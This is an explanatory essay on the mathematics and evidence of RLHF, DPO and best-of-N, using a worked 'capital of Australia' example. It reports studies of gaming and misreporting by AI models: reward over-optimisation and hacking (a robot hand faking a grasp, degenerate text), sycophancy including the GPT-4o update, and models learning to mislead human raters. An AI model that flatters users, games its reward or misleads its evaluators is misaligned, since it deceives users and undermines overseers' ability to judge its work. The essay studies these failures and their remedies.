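The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the starting model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the likelihood. Training then approximates the posterior, since maximising the objective is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from π\*. (Statisticians call this variational inference.)

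A likelihood can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example ensures this without changing the optimal policy. At β = 1, the likelihoods are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1. A filter that kept each reply from the starting model with probability equal to its likelihood would keep 24% of the replies, and those would have exactly the same distribution as replies from the optimal policy. At β = 0.25, it would keep only 2.7%. The trained policy approximates the filter's output without discarding any replies.

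Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning a language model. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while a method called Generative Distributional Control, which isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. That method minimises a different divergence from the same kind of target. They conclude that the success comes from minimising the divergence rather than from maximising the reward. This seems too strong, because the target π\* depends on the reward, and without a reward it is just the starting model. But the argument does separate two ways to fail, choosing a bad target and approximating a good one badly, and a better algorithm can only help with the second.

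They also admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Loss of variety

Without the penalty, the best policy always writes the top-scoring reply, or chooses among those that tie for the top score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and say that a better reward function or more thorough sampling wouldn't prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, any chance of writing a lower-scoring reply would still reduce the expected reward.

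A model's full distribution over answers is useful even for a question that needs only the best answer, such as one about a capital city. The probabilities of large models can be well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time, and a collapsed policy no longer provides this information. Some methods also improve accuracy by sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer, which doesn't help if every sample is the same.

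They list studies from 2017 to 2021 that observed less fluent or less varied text after training, as evidence that collapse occurs in practice. The studies covered translation (including experiments by Choshen and colleagues), summarisation, stories, video captions, dialogue, program code and the removal of bias. The models were far smaller than current chat models, so the studies show that the problem is real but not how large it is today.

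The penalty doesn't guarantee that variety stays the same. In the Australian example, the entropy over the three replies is 0.75 for the starting model, 0.89 at β = 1 and 0.91 at β = 0.5. It then falls to 0.61 at β = 0.25 and to zero without a penalty. Variety rises at first as the penalty weakens because the starting model's most likely reply has the lowest reward, so moving probability away from it spreads the probability more evenly. If the top-scoring reply were already the most likely one, variety would fall from the beginning.

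### Direct preference optimisation

The exact optimum raises the question of why anyone should search for it by trial and error. The obstacle is *Z*, which sums over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term with *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is the reward that the current policy implies,

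$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this reward into the loss that normally trains a reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in D} \log \sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\right).$$

The language model serves as its own reward model. The loss involves only human comparisons and the probabilities of existing texts, so ordinary backpropagation can minimise it.

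In the example, 73% of raters prefer "It's Canberra" to "Unsure", which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.5, DPO has to raise the log odds of "It's Canberra" against "Unsure" by 1/0.5 = 2. The starting odds were 0.38/0.60 = 0.63, and multiplying by e² gives 4.7, which matches the odds of 0.624 to 0.133 in the table of optimal policies. DPO also reproduces the raters' mistakes. With all three comparisons and β = 0.25, its optimal policy would answer "It's Sydney" 74% of the time.

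Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted by the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. The weighting seems to matter, because the model degenerated when Rafailov and colleagues left it out.

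"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. In writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward at every level of divergence from the starting model, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

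Since both methods aim for the same optimum, that last result is better evidence about PPO as an optimiser than about the objective. PPO may also have had poor settings. For conversations, the researchers tried a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. The experiments show that DPO is simple and works, but not that it beats well-tuned reinforcement learning.

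### The language model as a Q-function

The derivation of DPO treats a whole reply as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it token by token. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total reward to expect after taking a certain action in a certain state and choosing optimally from then on. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

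where *s* is the text so far, *a* is the next token, and *Q* includes the penalties. This is the softmax, the same calculation by which a language model turns its raw outputs (logits) into probabilities. One can therefore read the logits, multiplied by β, as a Q-function. It also follows that

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s),$$

where *s′* is the text after adding the token. The right-hand side is an advantage, calculated with values that take future penalties into account. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the Australian example gives these numbers:

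| Token | Change in log-probability | Ordinary advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| "It's" | +0.51 | +0.63 |
| "Canberra" | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| "Sydney" | +0.92 | +0.95 |

A model trained only on comparisons of whole replies can thus divide the credit among tokens, and Zhong and colleagues used this property to obtain their token rewards. Because of the same property, searching for a high-probability reply under a DPO model resembles searching for a high-reward one. The paper reports that beam search improved on the DPO model's ordinary output.

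The result applies to every language model, whether or not it was trained with DPO, because any set of logits is the optimal Q-function for some reward. That reward may be erratic and have nothing to do with what people want. So the token credits are meaningful only if training has come close to the optimum for a sensible reward.

### Best-of-N and the theoretical limit

Best-of-N selection leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The starting model writes *N* replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. With *N* = 4 in the example, the user sees "Unsure" only if all four replies are "Unsure", which has a probability of 0.60⁴ = 0.13. The user sees "It's Sydney" if at least one of the four replies says so, which has a probability of 0.08, and sees "It's Canberra" with the remaining probability of 0.79.

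Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.49 from the starting model. The optimal policy with that divergence would have an expected reward of 0.99, so best-of-4 achieves 93% of the possible gain. No reply can become more than *N* times as probable as under the starting model, which limits the divergence to log *N*. Best-of-*N* still exploits a faulty reward when *N* is large, since best-of-100 would return "It's Sydney" 87% of the time.

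Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a study from Apple published in May, measured how close such methods come to the optimum. They prove that the optimal policy's gain in expected reward is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta \left( D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*) \right).$$

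In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.169 and 0.157, which add up to the gain of 0.326. The study presents this as refuting an older rule that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. However, the two are compatible when the starting model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain is then σ²/β and the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the square-root rule holds exactly.

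A developer can estimate the limit before training by sampling replies from the starting model, scoring them and reweighting them by exp(*r*/β). About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough. The researchers used 10,000 samples per prompt, and compared the limit with best-of-N for *N* up to 10,000 and with 56 training runs of PPO and GRPO. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives the largest gain in learned reward within the range of divergence they studied.

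| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

At every level of divergence, best-of-N stayed close to the limit, while GRPO and PPO were clearly below it. The researchers considered the two best PPO runs on summaries to be too noisy for their main comparison.

The match is close at the highest divergences partly because, when β is very small, the reweighted estimate puts nearly all its weight on the best of the 10,000 samples, which is also the one best-of-10,000 picks. The agreement at lower divergences is more informative. The comparison is also hard on the trained policies, because best-of-N chooses separately for each prompt while a policy must handle all prompts with one set of parameters. All the gains are in learned reward, so the better optimiser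 doesn't necessarily write better text.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that training algorithms have considerable room to improve. Best-of-N can't simply replace them, because it generates *N* replies for every one the user sees. Rafailov and colleagues found that its benefit levelled off at 128 replies on conversations, and they consider it impractical even for moderate *N*. The Apple study did not include DPO because DPO has no separate reward model.

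### Sampling during training

DPO is an offline method, meaning it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. PPO, GRPO and RLOO are online methods, which learn from replies that the current policy writes during training. The difference matters when the comparisons don't cover what the policy might write. Suppose the dataset for the Australian prompt compares only "It's Canberra" with "Unsure". At β = 0.5, DPO's loss is lowest when the odds between these two are 4.7, whether "It's Sydney" has a probability of 0.24 or 0.90. If the policy drifted towards "It's Sydney" under an online method, that reply would appear in the samples and receive a score and a penalty. The score would still be an extrapolation, because the reward model's training comparisons didn't include that reply.

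*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, which combines DPO's loss with sampling. At each step, the current policy generates several replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a new pair for the loss. This keeps the pairs close to what the policy generates, but it requires the reward model that DPO was meant to remove.

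In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training should help. All the information about what people want is in the comparisons. Fitting a reward model to them can only lose some of it, and the policy's own samples add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy, however few comparisons there are, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect. Yet they cite several academic, industrial and open-source studies in which online methods did better than purely offline ones.

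The standard explanation from robotics for the advantage of online learning is that the learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Some researchers doubt that this applies to text, since a language model can't take back a token it has written unless it has some way to backtrack. To test other explanations, they trained models on Reddit summaries and used DPO's loss for both online and offline training, so that a difference in the optimiser couldn't explain the results. They found evidence against three ideas as complete explanations: that online methods keep the policy closer to the starting model, that sampling makes the computation easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data.

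The explanation they favour is a gap between generation and verification. Judging a summary is often easier than writing one, so a simple rule may be enough to judge well, and a network can learn a simple rule from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO has to find a good policy directly. If this is right, online training should have little advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. They describe this explanation only as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

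The main argument against online training is that generating text at every step is slow, especially for a research agent, because each sample requires a long series of searches. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore proposes sampling only once, before training. The fine-tuned starting model makes several attempts at each task, and pairing the two best with the two worst gives four comparisons per task, about 21,000 in all. DPO then trains on these comparisons without further searches. The comparisons come from the model that DPO starts from, but they become less relevant as the policy changes.

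Online training can also be hard to tune. In the Apple study's 13 PPO runs on the safety task, the largest gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on settings such as β and the step size. On summaries it ranged from 0.011 to 0.214. GRPO's gains on safety varied less, from 1.886 to 2.117. A developer who can do only one or two runs may therefore do better with an offline method, even if a well-tuned online method would score higher. Online training also relies more on the reward model, because it keeps producing new text that no rater has compared.

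## Why a higher reward can mean worse text

The learned reward can rise during training while the text gets worse. This can happen because the reward model wrongly predicts how raters would judge a reply, or because the raters misjudge the reply themselves. Collecting more comparisons can correct the model's predictions, but not a mistake that most raters share.

### True quality in the Australian example

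Suppose the true quality of the three replies is 0 for "Unsure", 1 for "It's Canberra" and −1 for "It's Sydney", since a false answer is worse than none. The learned rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the averages for the best policy at each strength of the KL penalty.

| β | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.38 |
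| 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.48 |
| No penalty | 2.00 | −1.00 |

At first, most of the probability moves from "Unsure" to "It's Canberra", which improves the text. As the penalty weakens further, the probability moves on to "It's Sydney". Quality peaks at a β of about 0.87, and the policy is worse than the starting model when β is below about 0.48. The learned reward rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watches only that reward would miss the decline in quality.

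Best-of-N selection follows the same course. True quality rises from 0.36 with one sample to 0.73 with five, then falls to −0.73 with 100.

The raters are at fault here, because the reward model predicts their choices exactly. But the numbers would be the same if the raters knew the capital and the reward model's training comparisons had never included "It's Sydney". The model might have extrapolated a score of 2 from agreeable replies to other prompts, and a few comparisons with the new reply would then correct the score. To tell the two causes apart, a developer has to show raters the policy's new replies and check the raters' verdicts against the facts.

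### A reward model in place of people

Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimisation with human raters. As they optimised harder against their reward model for summaries, the predicted preference kept rising, but people eventually liked the summaries less. Measuring this relationship precisely takes many human labels.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing people with a reward model. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, calling them "gold" scores, and used them to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using either best-of-N or PPO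 without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

*R* is the gain in gold score. The constant *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it; both are fitted separately for each method. Best-of-N peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) under the first formula and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) under the second and loses its whole gain at 2.7 times that distance, which is 7.4 times the divergence.

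Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for *N* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. That is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data would be. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold close to the starting model, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons worked much better.

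A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger ones.

PPO also needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it through over-optimisation. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

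### Noise and unfamiliar text

Gao and colleagues relate these curves to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One form of it needs only random error. Suppose the learned reward equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. A reply with a high learned reward then probably has both a good true score and lucky noise. The expected share of the gain that is real is

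$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{true score})}{\text{Var}(\text{true score}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the learned reward is a gain in the true score. The true score improves more slowly than the learned reward but never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline.

The likelier explanation is that optimisation pushes the policy into text unlike the reward model's training data. Longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, so long that the extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues report very long answers from optimised policies in other experiments, even when a short answer would have been better.

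In a more extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward on a test task and trained without a KL penalty. One continuation of a love story began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier had learned which words appear in happy text, but not what such text looks like as a whole.

Reward models can also differ from people on ordinary text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied superficial features such as verbosity while holding other things fixed. On average, these features correlated +0.36 with the preferences of reward models and −0.12 with those of people. A policy that learns to add them will raise its reward while producing text that people like slightly less.

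### Later measurements

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and related methods. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with half the error of a quadratic formula. Correcting the objective for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. These experiments used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality, so they also lack human judges.

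Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true scores of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of *M* comparisons can mention at most 2*M* replies, and nothing is known about any other reply. The best of that many draws lies roughly σ√(2 log 2*M*) above the average. With *K* as the limit on the KL divergence, they prove that no method can gain more than

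$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the chance that a given reply is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more units of divergence, and optimising beyond that risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while *M* itself explained 57.1%. But log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the proposed rule. The square root fitted clearly better only for the larger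 reward models trained on noise-free labels.

The results firmly support the broader finding that returns on data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting or reweighting sampled replies, and leave policy training and tests with human raters to future work.

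### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write cheerful continuations when a change to their code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write text that an accurate reward model would score low. They explain that flipping the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy stayed close to natural language.

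The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, whatever its mood. Because the sign of the reward was reversed, the policy soon wrote only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to halt a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line.

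Neither cause applied here, because the raters judged correctly and the reward model had learned from them well enough to identify the worst possible output. The case also shows the limits of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent but did not make it acceptable.

### Remedies for a faulty reward model

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new replies and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose *k* rounds of training each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, with a new reward model for each round. If the distances add up and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

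$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d) + b\,d \log k.$$

Each extra round helps less because the gain grows with log *k*. Four rounds would gain 1.39*bd* more than one round. The shortfall from plain noise would remain. These are predictions, and the researchers didn't run the repeated training.

Ziegler's summarization experiments provide some direct evidence. The researchers trained two policies with 60,000 labels each, one using comparisons collected throughout training and the other using only comparisons of the starting model's summaries. Raters preferred the first policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Collecting comparisons throughout training made little difference on the simpler tasks of writing cheerful or descriptive prose. The researchers caution that results varied considerably between runs, so the gap on summaries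 could be largely noise.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, when *n* reward models are averaged, the gap between the result and what training on the true reward would produce shrinks at a rate of 1/√*n*, so four times as many models would halve it. This depends on the models' errors cancelling out. Averaging doesn't remove an error that every model shares, such as giving "It's Sydney" a score of 2.

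Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a set-up like Gao's and optimised a cautious combination of several reward models' scores, such as the lowest. This almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-N. With PPO it reduced the problem, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce such failures but don't remove them, because the models tend to share the same errors, as might be expected when they learn from the same comparisons.

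A stronger KL penalty limits the damage from any error in the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between training on a faulty reward and training on the true one grows with the size of the error and with 1/β. But the penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues it improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

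Developers can also correct particular errors in a reward model by fine-tuning it on extra pairs of texts built to break the link between superficial features and preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, this lowered the average mismatch with human preferences by 6.9%, a modest gain. The method works only for features that someone has already identified.

All these measures rely on the raters being right. Gao and colleagues identify the gap between raters' labels and what people intend as a separate source of over-optimisation, but their experiments leave it out. In their example, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The raters approved of what they saw on the screen, so a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have taught the same behaviour.

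### When raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, is the best-studied example of a fault that raters may pass on to a model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparison data, raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one, and optimising for the reward models' scores sometimes made replies less truthful.

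Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when training makes such behaviour more common. Let *g* be 1 for a reply that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other. For the best policy under the KL penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z(x)}.$$

(Their β is the inverse of the β used here.) The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, with all averages taken over the starting model's replies. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that replies with the behaviour have a higher average e^(*r*/β) than replies without it.

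In the Australian example, only "It's Sydney" agrees with the user. At β = 1, the average of the product is 0.02 × 7.39 = 0.148, and the product of the averages is 0.02 × 1.78 = 0.036. Dividing their difference by *Z* = 1.78 gives 0.063, which is the rise in the probability of "It's Sydney", from 0.020 to 0.083.

The equation holds for any measurable behaviour, so it doesn't by itself show that RLHF causes sycophancy. A developer can use it to estimate the change in a behaviour before training, from the starting model's replies and their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the same identity with true quality in place of *g*. For the Australian example, this version gives a change in quality of +0.14 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 0.25, which matches the earlier table.

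When the penalty is strong, only the average rewards determine the direction of the change, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the penalty is weak, the highest rewards matter most, and the direction can reverse. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while 90% of correcting replies get 0 and the other 10% are excellent and get 3. The correcting replies average only 0.3, so a strong penalty makes agreement more common. Once β falls below about 1.07, the excellent corrections have enough influence to make agreement less common than before training.

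Shapira and colleagues also show that the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability of agreement, so it shrinks when the starting model is confident. Their conclusion that confidence effectively eliminates the problem holds only for fairly mild optimisation. The Australian model gives the false answer a probability of 0.02, but at β = 0.25 the best policy gives it 0.74.

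### From raters' choices to the reward

The same paper traces the difference in average reward back to the raters. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, one can compute the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the average of these logarithms equals the average reward of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting replies.

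This average can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing reply most of the time. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is plainly absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like a supportive tone without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief. The second reason leads them to conjecture, though they haven't tested it, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies.

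### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

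On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. On most prompts, the correcting replies had the higher average score, so these reward models don't generally score flattery higher.

Replies written under instructions to support the user may also sound warmer or more assured. The researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment, so some of the measured preference could be for style rather than agreement.

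In a second test, they divided the prompts by whether replies that agreed with the false belief had a higher average reward than replies that didn't. They then applied best-of-N to replies from a model that hadn't written the original ones. As *N* grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the reward difference predicted. An openly available policy trained with PPO also agreed with false beliefs more often than its starting model did.

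These tests show that optimisation amplifies a preference already present in the reward, but they don't show where that preference came from. In the theory, it comes from raters because the reward model is assumed to have unlimited data and no errors of its own. The actual reward models are small and were trained on limited data, so their errors could account for part of the 30% to 40%.

### Evidence in the comparisons themselves

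In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study published in October, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreeable replies directly in human comparisons. They used a language model to grade how much each reply agreed with the user and, separately, whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, the model's grades matched people's about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more, equally or less agreeable than the other reply.

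| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, from Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters preferred agreement on average, but only weakly, and often where agreement was right. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in HH and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, so the large gap there fits the conjecture about raters who judge replies to their own messages. However, the datasets also differ in their instructions and in the kinds of claims users make.

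Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They also point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, and a model can still learn to associate agreement with reward everywhere. Sycophancy would then come from the reward model's extrapolation, even if every rater had judged well.

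Even a weak preference can be harmful. If 55% of comparisons favor the response that agrees, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is only 0.20. At β = 0.1, a value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20/0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't automatically solve the problem. The Meta researchers searched for values likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on rubrics that either stressed or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that stressed them. Random values shifted it in both directions, so the effect depends on which values the rubric targets.

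Some sycophancy also comes from the context a model receives after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A past conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The models' parameters were the same in every condition, so these changes came from the context. A developer who measures sycophancy only on questions without context may therefore underestimate it in a product that stores information about its users.

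### The GPT-4o update of spring 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days, after users complained that it praised poor ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

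This resembles the choice of weights in the Australian example, where the model gets a learned reward plus *w* points for correctness, and the false answer becomes more likely once *w* falls below 1. Adding a reward that favours agreement has the same effect as lowering *w*.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly gone well, including trials in which a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. User ratings had helped train the model, so users' approval in a short trial was weak evidence that it had improved.

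Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports as consistent with their theory. But the reports are OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake, and the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The reports make the user ratings a plausible cause of the behaviour but don't show how much of it the ratings caused.

### Raters who miss the errors

Raters can also approve of bad text because they don't notice what is wrong with it. The copied summaries of 2019 show how far such judgements can stray from the intended goal. Raters preferred summaries from Ziegler's policy to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A program that just copied the first three sentences did even better, beating the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time.

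The copying policy's summaries were more accurate than a supervised model's. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 accurate for the copying policy, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. But they doubted that accuracy explained the strong preference for copied summaries over human-written ones, and they acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers evaluated.

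*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model's errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems, then compared their verdicts with the correct ones. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

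Nobody had trained the models to deceive. If a convincing wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one and is easier to produce, a policy gradient makes it more common. In this experiment, the text changed while the raters' skill stayed the same, so a rater's accuracy on the starting model's replies can overstate their accuracy on the trained policy's. People with more time or better tools might have caught more errors, so the figures apply to quick checks of hard material.

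### Remedies for raters' mistakes

Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't help when most raters make the same mistake, and it can make careless work harder to catch. Ziegler's team collected labels this way, so the reward model might have learned from a poor labeller's choices before the team identified that person. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches instead, which leaves time to check them between rounds of training.

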